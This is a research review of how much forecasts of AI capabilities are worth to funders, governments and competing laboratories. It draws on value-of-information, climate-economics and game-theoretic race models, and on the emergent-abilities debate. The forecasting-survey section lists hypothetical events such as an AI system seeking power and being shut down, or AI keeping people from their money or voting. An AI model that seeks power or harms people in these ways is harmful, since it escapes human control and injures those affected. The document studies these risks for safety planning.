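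The largest gains from correcting a forecast were about as big as the gain from switching from the community's actual spending to the best schedule. Funders could therefore have gained about as much by acting on what they already believed. They were spending less than even the medium forecast justified, so both forecasts supported spending more. Cook adds that the model probably understates the gain for a funder who becomes convinced of short timelines, because that funder's extra money does more good when everyone else is spending too little.

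### How much weight the ceiling can bear

The 10% cap applies to learning which of two broad forecasts is right. A funder who learned that the medium forecast was right still would not know whether AGI would arrive in 2030 or 2060, and might want very different schedules for those two dates. Knowing the exact date could therefore be worth more than 10%, but Cook's four scores are not enough to calculate how much more.

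The results depend on the inputs, which are Cook's own best guesses. A forecast adds the most when the problem is hard, with a 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived at once. It adds little when the problem is easy and that chance is 25%, because the funder then does well on any schedule. Cook expected smaller gains from a version of the model that treats the other inputs as uncertain too. A reader of the original model also noticed that its estimate of the value of spending after a public alarm about AI seemed to depend on the units of money, which should make no difference.

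Models differ on how much a funder's plans should depend on when AGI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* puts the best spending rate at or below 5% a year even if AGI is expected soon, though it states that its model is not correct and uses it mainly to check an intuition. Cook and Corlouer's best rates run up to 35%. If the best rate moves only within a narrow range, a forecast can't change the funder's plans much.

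Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points to another factor, leverage, which is how much good the same resources do in each scenario. Some people argue that money does more good if timelines are short, because fewer people are working on that scenario and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. If they are right, funders need a forecast less. Suppose money achieved three times as much when the short forecast is right, tripling both scores in that column of the table. At even odds, the funder should then plan for the short forecast, and the cap would fall from 10% to about 6% of what the funder could achieve without a better forecast.

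The short forecast gave AGI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2025. A funder who initially gave that forecast a 50% probability of being right should have lowered that probability when 2025 passed without AGI, but only to between 43% and 50%. According to Cook's results, a shift of that size is hardly worth acting on. The capabilities AI systems have gained since 2022 are much stronger evidence, and they point towards shorter timelines.

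A real forecast also takes time to produce. Cook roughly calculates how long somebody should spend thinking about timelines instead of working, but warns readers not to rely on the result much. Thinking about timelines helps people most if they turn out to have more time than they guessed, because they can follow their improved plan for more years.

### Which events would change forecasters' minds

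The Forecasting Research Institute asked which questions about AI are worth forecasting. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as AI reducing the population to below 5,000. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a great deal.

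The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and later about 20 minutes on each question on a shortlist. They estimated how likely the event in each question was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered parts of the shortlist.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how far its answer would move a person's belief, on average. Let U be extinction and c the event in question. The score is

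VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

VOI stands for value of information. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event whose probability moves from p to q, it is

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

McCaslin and colleagues then divide the score by the highest possible score, which a question would get if its answer settled whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer removes, on average.

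Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. An event with even odds of happening would raise this to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The first term of the formula is half of 0.0122 and the second is half of 0.0167, which add up to about 0.0145. The highest possible score for this forecaster is 0.325, so learning whether the event happened would remove about 4.5% of the uncertainty on average, even though one answer would leave the risk estimate three times as high as the other.

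Scores in the study were mostly lower still. The table gives the averages for some of the shortlisted questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of whether it is aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
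| Before 2040, machines match human intelligence | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| By 2030, AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The last three rows cover the questions closest to when a capability will emerge. For the superforecasters, knowing for certain whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040 would remove only about 1/700 of their uncertainty about extinction. The experts' score for the same question was 30 times as high. Their average initial estimate of the risk was also much higher, at 17% compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. Only four experts rated this question, so their average might have been quite different with another four.

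One person can also account for most of a score. The superforecasters' average of 3.55% for the first event in the table comes largely from a single respondent, who thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions.

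Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = .025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison probably overstates the interview questions' advantage. Several had reached the shortlist because the same eight superforecasters rated them highly in the quick round, while the researchers picked the popular questions mainly by how many people had used them. Popular questions may also interest people for reasons unrelated to extinction.

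### Changing a belief and improving a decision

A belief can change a lot without changing what anyone should do. Suppose the forecaster with the 10% estimate advises a ministry about a catastrophe that would cost 100, and a precaution that costs 2 would prevent it. The ministry should take the precaution if the risk is above 2%. It should do so whether the answer moves the estimate to 15% or to 5%, so the answer is worth nothing for this decision.

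If the precaution costs 10 instead, the ministry does equally well with either option at a risk of 10%. With the answer, it would pay for the precaution half the time and accept an expected damage of 5 the rest of the time. Its average cost would fall from 10 to 7.5, so the answer is now worth 2.5 to the ministry, although the question's score is still 4.5%.

A question with a very low score can still be useful. Knowing the month in which a model will be able to help people make weapons might not change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk by 2100, but it would let a laboratory know when its safeguards have to be ready. The superforecasters' low scores for capability questions therefore show only that they think these milestones are weak evidence about whether humanity will survive the century.

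Larger changes in belief are more likely to affect decisions. Seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk for combinations of four alarming events, including the first two in the table. Their average estimate was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Knowing whether the events will happen could therefore change a decision about a precaution worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, but not about one worth taking at 0.1%, because the risk would be higher than that even if none did.

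The average had been only 0.25% in the main survey months earlier. One superforecaster had since gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, years before any of the four questions reached its deadline. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or simply thinking through the scenarios, may have changed their minds. If it was the latter, the two learned something from the exercise that they hadn't learned from any forecast.

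A decision-maker also needs to know why an event would change the estimated risk. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if there were a serious warning sign from AI than if there weren't. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader objected that a warning might make politicians and the public take the danger seriously, and so reduce the overall risk. Both could be true, since a warning may indicate that AI is more dangerous than people thought and also prompt them to act. Interviewees were not asked to separate what an event indicates about the risk from how it affects the risk. A government deciding how to respond to a warning would need to know how much each response would reduce the risk. McCaslin and colleagues describe forecasts of that kind as a later stage of research.

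It is too early to say whether the forecasters judged their own reactions correctly. The first deadlines for the interview questions fall in 2030, when the researchers propose to check whether people change their minds as they said they would. One of the popular questions in the comparison is whether OpenAI will announce by the end of June 2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public in August 2024, in a series that runs until 2100.

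### What climate economists have calculated

Climate economists can put a value on decisions as well as beliefs, because their models include the decision. A single model calculates emissions, warming and the cost of switching to cleaner energy, so a researcher can find the best policy with and without a piece of knowledge and compare the two. Cooke and colleagues noted in 2016 that most of this work assumes somebody learns a physical quantity with certainty at a set date, which amounts to assuming perfect prediction.

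Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, studied climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms in response to greenhouse gases. Their imagined planner wants at least a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C, and suffers a penalty for each year and degree above that. Learning the exact sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 would be worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of the world's consumption every year, or up to a third of what the planner would otherwise spend on cutting emissions.

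The benefit of learning how sensitive the climate is depends on how strict the planner's climate target is. A planner with a strict target cuts emissions hard in any case, so most of the benefit comes from learning that the climate is not very sensitive and cutting less. If the target is lax, the planner benefits mainly from learning that the climate is very sensitive and avoiding some of the warming. Similarly, a perfect forecast of AI capabilities mainly lets a cautious laboratory drop precautions it doesn't need, and helps a careless one avoid some of the harm.

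Climate studies disagree about how quickly such knowledge loses its value. Neubersch and colleagues found that its value halves if it comes about 5 to 15 years later, depending on how much the planner discounts the future. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports Chris Hope's estimate of a much slower loss. He calculated that halving the uncertainty about the warming response over 70 years would be worth $10.3 trillion if people could adjust emissions by 2020 and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030, a loss of about 6% for a ten-year delay.

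The two studies measure different things, but the 2 °C target probably explains part of the gap. Emissions soon use up what the target allows, and learning more later cannot undo them. Hope's model instead puts a dollar value on the damage at any temperature. The value of an AI forecast would similarly fall fastest if some mistake soon became impossible to reverse. Hope also says the world would gain the trillions only if it adjusted its emissions in the best way once it had the information.

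In climate policy, learning how much damage extreme warming would do may be worth more than learning how sensitive the climate is. *The value of information for integrated assessment models of climate change* (Newbold and Marten, 2014) estimated what share of consumption a planner would pay, before setting a carbon tax, for a new study of climate sensitivity, of the damage from moderate warming or of the damage from extreme warming. The study of damage from extreme warming was worth the most. Similarly, the hypothetical laboratory gained more from learning how harmful a capability was than from learning whether it was coming, but a climate model can't show how the two compare for AI.

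A badly designed decision rule can make knowledge look harmful. Neubersch and colleagues explain that many climate studies look for the cheapest way to meet a target with a given probability, such as 66%. This rule lets a planner miss the target in the worst third of cases. If the planner learns that one of those cases is real, the target may be impossible to meet, or so expensive that the planner would have preferred not to know. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a penalty that grows as temperatures rise further above the target. An AI laboratory that promised to keep the chance of a disaster below a fixed figure could have the same problem, because an exact forecast would move that chance close to 0% or 100%.

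The value of information also depends on which dangers and remedies an analyst includes. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) gave an example in which the choice for reducing global catastrophic risk is either to track and deflect asteroids for $7.5 billion or to stockpile a year's food for all of humanity for $1.8 trillion. Barrett calculated that research would increase the risk reduction per dollar if it cost less than $400 million when the analysis covered only asteroids and comets, or less than $2 billion when it also covered nuclear war.

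With nuclear war included, food stockpiles had an 80% chance of being the better purchase, so research might well change the choice. With nuclear war excluded, asteroid tracking had a 99.9% chance of being better. Ordinary EVPI should be close to zero in that case, because research would almost never change the choice. Barrett's formula can give a positive value even when the choice stays the same, so its results are not directly comparable with the other figures here. But the example shows why a forecast may be worth more to a government that divides its money among several dangers than to an agency responsible for only one.

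Having to wait for information is not necessarily a reason to delay action. *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies* (Bauer, Mcisaac and Hallegatte, 2024) found that the cheapest strategy is to invest more aggressively when the climate is uncertain and changing course is costly. Starting late may mean having to rush the change. The same problem arises with AI safeguards that need several rounds of improvement.

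Unlike the arrival date of an AI capability, climate sensitivity stays the same whatever people do after learning it, and this difference matters for all these calculations. Climate tipping points, beyond which a natural system changes abruptly, are a closer parallel, because people's actions determine whether they reach one. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, modelled a decision-maker who may receive a warning before a tipping point. A warning helps show where the danger lies, but when none comes, the decision-maker may take more risk than before. Similarly, a laboratory with a good warning system might keep training larger models until it received a warning. It could be better off on average and still be more likely to cross a dangerous threshold.

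## Models of rival developers: when better information raises or lowers risk

The calculations so far treat each laboratory, ministry or funder as if it were alone and could ignore any forecast it had no use for. A laboratory with competitors can also ignore a forecast, but its rivals will respond to the fact that it has one, and they may have the same forecast themselves. Better information can therefore leave every laboratory worse off, or put everyone else in more danger.

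### Why rivals cannot simply ignore information

Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* describes a two-player game with two possible states. Player 2 has three moves: a compromise that does best on average, and two others that are each best in one of the states. When neither player knows the state, player 2 compromises, player 1 picks the reply that suits the compromise, and each gets a payoff of 2. If player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows that it has, player 1 changes its reply because player 2 will no longer compromise, and each gets 1. If player 2 learns the state secretly, player 1 still expects the compromise, and player 2 gets 3.

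The knowledge is useful to player 2, but the harm comes from player 1's reaction to it. Player 2 could promise to compromise anyway, but player 1 would have no reason to believe it. The website Game Theory 101 explains that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible, and private information can destroy that credibility.

Information can also do harm when everyone receives it at once. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and another does the reverse. If both kinds of year are equally likely, they can agree to share and have 50 sacks each whatever the weather. But if a forecaster announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none, which is worse than a certain 50 for anyone who dislikes risk.

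Hirshleifer (1971) argued that a community should pay nothing for an outsider to tell everyone at once which future will occur. A short commentary, *social value of homo economicus* (2009), objects that this conflicts with common sense and experience. The objection is right whenever people can do something useful with the forecast, such as planting a crop that suits the weather. Hirshleifer's answer holds for the two farmers because they can only trade. If only one of them learned the weather, that farmer could still profit at the other's expense. Hirshleifer pointed out that people may therefore seek information that is of no use to society.

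### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which more knowledge raises the chance of an AI disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

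A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI first, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity runs from 0, if teams don't mind who wins, to 1, if losing is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

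| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the second row, μ is 2 and the enmity is 1. If the teams know nothing and both are fully safe, each has an even chance of winning. A team that reduced its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points, but it would also face a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which would cancel that gain. It therefore has no reason to reduce its safety.

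A team that knows it is weak has less reason to take precautions, because it will probably be beaten if it is careful, and its precautions matter only if it wins. In this row, a team chooses a safety level of half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it wins.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests. If the leader were ahead by 0.3 and chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing a level just below 0.2. It would do so because it prefers a nearly 20% chance of success to a hated rival's victory. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety to 0.3, at which point the other team could win only by taking no precautions at all. In general, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

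With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough to make the leader fully safe, so publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42% in the fourth row. But in this model, knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing something. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to that ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories today know much more about their own progress, so the practical choice is mostly between keeping capabilities private and revealing them.

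*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner gives a fixed share of its profits to good causes, provided that every firm has signed up. In this model, firms often have more reason to join once they know each other's capabilities, whereas the weather forecast wrecked the farmers' agreement.

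Their formulas show why even a known leader might sign. Suppose the enmity is 1, the leader is ahead by 0.5, and each firm values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it keeps. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.5, while the other firm gets nothing. If the winner has to donate half its profits, the other firm has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.9. The expected payoffs are then 0.81 for the leader and 0.36 for the other firm. Unlike the farmers' agreement, which only divided a fixed harvest, this one also makes a disaster less likely.

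### How luck changes the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped this assumption and reached a more favourable view of openness. They study two states instead of several teams, but keep the trade-off between safety and speed. If kᵢ is state i's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

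P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, and 99% of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Once capabilities are published, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut corners to win. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, publication makes the race safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe the exception, where publication raises the risk, as a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

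Luck makes a close contest safer because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by less. For two equal states, a reduction of 0.01 in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by about ten percentage points if m is 40, but by only one point if m is 4. States that know they are equally capable therefore become much more careful as m falls. A state that knows only its own capability has to allow for a larger gap, and a little luck hardly matters when the gap is large, so its safety rises more slowly.

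Despite their different conclusions, both models find that a state or team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, is at least as safe as one that knows only its own. They also agree that a close, public and highly decisive race is dangerous if the rivals hate losing enough. They differ in how much a small lead counts, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and developers understand how their resources turn into results. That description fits language models better than it fitted AI research in 2013.

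Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefits of openness with the missile race of the 1950s. The American air force thought the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the public success of Sputnik showed that the contest was close and the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they test the model only loosely, because the American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong, while the states in the model always know the true odds.

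### Racing and pacing when firms can respond

Each competitor in these models makes only one choice, so none can respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. They wanted to find out when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, and published the model in September 2026, when leaders of several AI companies were calling for slower development.

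Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions' preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and its probability per unit of time (the hazard) stays the same or grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

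Until then, each firm's profit is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always advance at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as it rises, and a firm that is behind races to catch up. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

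| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Firms that start level at the threshold do not pace forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is how much faster profits grow if both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold. When the hazard is below this cutoff, a firm gains by racing even if its rival does the same. The higher cutoff is the extra growth one firm gets from racing when its rival races regardless. When the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival won't.

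Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and the hazard is 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Relative to initial profit, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth about 0.34. Both firms prefer to pace, but both will race if each is sure the other will.

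Information about the hazard can therefore improve or worsen safety. Evidence that persuaded both firms the hazard was above the higher cutoff would rule out permanent racing, while evidence that it was below the lower cutoff would rule out permanent pacing. Even a firm that follows the pacing strategy keeps racing if the frontier is already far above the threshold, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue during the pause.

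Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that firms keep new models private for a fixed time before releasing them. In the example, a firm that secretly starts racing gets about 0.34 if its rival notices at once and races too, but 0.42 if the rival never notices. Pacing gives it 0.40, so the firm does better by racing only if the secret lasts long enough. Once the rival sees the new model and starts racing, both firms are at full speed and the firm that started first keeps its lead.

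When the effective hazard is low, firms won't pace together even with a short delay, and when it is high enough, they can pace together whatever the delay. The delay matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs and stays below the higher one however far ahead the frontier gets. For those cases, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

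Knowing a rival's capability therefore makes this race safer, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it often makes the race more dangerous. Their model is a single contest, so a developer who learns that a rival is close has a reason to neglect safety. In this race the contest continues, and the prospect of being found out can remove the advantage of doing so.

### Warnings that reach a rival

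A laboratory can also reveal its progress without meaning to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous capability and can choose to publish it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A warning allows defenders to repair vulnerable software, but it also reaches a competitor deciding whether to start its next research effort sooner.

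In the model, a warning proves that the danger is real but includes no direct evidence of how advanced the sender is. However, advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so the competitor can infer that the sender is more likely to be advanced. Let q be the probability that a laboratory with evidence of danger is advanced, and let u be the threshold probability at which the competitor would find it worthwhile to accelerate. A warning can prompt the competitor to accelerate only if q is greater than u.

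In Ding's example, the competitor gains 10 by accelerating if the sender is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way, the competitor loses 3 by accelerating and another 3 because the confirmed danger makes haste riskier. It therefore accelerates only if it thinks the sender has at least a 60% chance of being advanced, so u is 0.6. Since q is 0.7, which is above u, warnings lead to pursuit. This assumes the competitor can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large, news of it would discourage the competitor instead.

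Pursuit reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and a less advanced one's by 1, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. If the competitor accelerated after every warning, too few advanced laboratories would publish warnings to make accelerating worthwhile. The competitor therefore accelerates after only some warnings, at a rate that results in 60% of published warnings coming from advanced laboratories.

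This balance explains why rewarding laboratories for warnings also increases pursuit. A larger reward tempts more of the advanced laboratories to publish warnings, which would make a warning stronger evidence of progress. The competitor responds by accelerating more often, which discourages enough advanced laboratories from publishing to bring their share of warnings back to 60%. The table shows results for two levels of a laboratory's total benefit from warning, including any reward.

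| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with evidence that publish it | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories with evidence that publish it | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60% | 61% |
| Warnings after which the competitor accelerates | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 |

A regulator who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, from a similar mix of laboratories, and might miss that the race had become fiercer. With no reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the accident risk in this model, because a laboratory that publishes only to avoid an accident will do so only if the repairs prevent more danger than the pursuit creates. In the example, a modest reward makes warnings even more useful, but a large one makes them harmful.

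Compulsory publication would remove the doubt that holds the competitor back. The competitor would know that 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, so it would accelerate every time. With Ding's numbers, this would raise the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points.

If laboratories with a benefit of 4 can also report confidentially to a somewhat smaller group of defenders, the competitor accelerates after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

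### What people do when they fall behind

All these results assume that competitors calculate their best move correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people actually play. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

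The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points. But the winner could lose everything, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that when two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

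The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = .048) and was not significant in an analysis that left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Players could always see their opponent's progress, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved with less information.

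### What a shared arrival date would change

These studies concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities and choices, or of the danger itself. None tests what happens when everyone knows exactly when a capability will arrive. *To regulate or not* (2019) comes closest, with a race that takes a set number of development rounds to finish. The studies' results still help in working out how a shared date might affect risk.

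A predicted date can reveal to a laboratory that it is behind, even if the prediction doesn't identify the leader. Suppose a forecaster announces that the first model with a certain capability will appear in March. A laboratory that expected to get there in June learns that it is three months behind a rival. If skipping safety tests would save four months, the laboratory now knows that it can win by skipping them. It has less reason to take that risk if the time saved would be only one month, because it would still finish second or worse.

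A perfect forecast could also make the race more decisive. If it gave an arrival date for each plan the laboratories might follow, every laboratory could see exactly how much caution it would have to give up to finish first, and luck would no longer make the result uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar change in the Manhattan Project. By 1942 American officials could forecast the remaining time to a bomb quite accurately, and the project then put less effort into safety relative to speed.

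A known date can also give a contest between laboratories a fixed end. Suppose two laboratories have agreed to test every model thoroughly. Each earns 3 a month while both keep the agreement and 1 while both break it. If only one breaks it, that laboratory earns 5 that month and the other earns nothing. Each month there is a 10% chance that a decisive capability arrives and ends the contest, which therefore lasts ten months on average. A laboratory that breaks the agreement gains 2 immediately, but if its rival then stops testing too, it loses 2 in every later month. Both therefore have good reason to keep the agreement, and each earns 30 on average.

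If both laboratories learn the exact month in which the capability will arrive, neither has to fear retaliation in the last month, so both break the agreement then. Since they will do that whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to keep the agreement in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Each laboratory now earns 10 on average, which is 20 less than without the perfect forecast. A vaguer forecast that always left at least an even chance of another month would have done no harm, so an imperfect forecast can be worth more to rivals than a perfect one.

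As in Liu's game, a laboratory that secretly knew the date would gain. It could keep the agreement until the last month and then break it, earning 32 on average and leaving its rival with 27.

This example assumes that the contest ends when the capability arrives. If the laboratories expect to go on competing afterwards, they can still punish each other for breaking the agreement, so it may survive. The backward reasoning also requires each laboratory to be sure that the other will follow it. A distant date may have little effect at first. A prize of 100 averages 1 a month if it is a hundred months away, but 20 a month if it is five months away, so the pressure to cut corners could rise as the date approaches.

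A shared forecast can also help laboratories work together. Suppose a capability will arrive in one of four quarters, all equally likely. Two laboratories can run a joint defence effort that costs each of them 2 a quarter. It is worth 6 to each, but only if both take part in the quarter when the capability arrives. Without a forecast, preparing for one quarter is worth 1.5 to each laboratory on average, which is less than the cost, and preparing for all four costs 8, which is more than the 6 it brings, so they do best not to prepare. If both know the date, and each knows that the other knows it, they can prepare in the right quarter and gain 4 each after costs. If only one laboratory knew the date, it would gain nothing by preparing without the other.

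Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether arriving first brings a large reward. No developer is rewarded when criminals become able to find software flaws automatically, so publishing the date of that event would mainly help software companies prepare together. Publishing the date when AI will be able to do most AI research would be more dangerous, because the first laboratory to build such AI might gain a lasting lead. A government that knew this second date might do better to tell defenders and safety inspectors confidentially than to announce it to every competitor.

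## Training experiments on forecasting abilities before they appear

To find out how close real forecasts come to the perfect ones assumed in these calculations, researchers train a series of models, forecast what a larger or more fully trained model will be able to do, and check the forecast against the result. In 2022 Wei and colleagues thought that nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Researchers have since argued over how many of these abilities really appear suddenly, and have learned to forecast some of them.

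### How scoring can produce a jump

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps in test scores appear because the tests give credit only when every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability pᴸ.

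| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

When a model's accuracy on individual tokens rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, it gets more than five times as many ten-token answers right. The same improvement hardly changes its score on 100-token answers, where nearly all the visible progress comes after 0.95.

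Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using problems such as adding two four-digit numbers. Scores on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when they marked each answer right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also wrote many more test questions, and found that small models that had seemed to fail completely did better than chance. A short test can easily miss such a weak ability, since a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

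Researchers have reported many emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a mark only if the model's answer exactly matches the expected one. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives a mark only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. Under both rules, a model gets no credit for getting closer to the correct answer.

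However, people sometimes need an all-or-nothing score. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a programmer gains little from a model that gets 95% of the tokens right. A sudden increase in working programs therefore matters to the programmer, even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

### Why a smooth measure does not give a date

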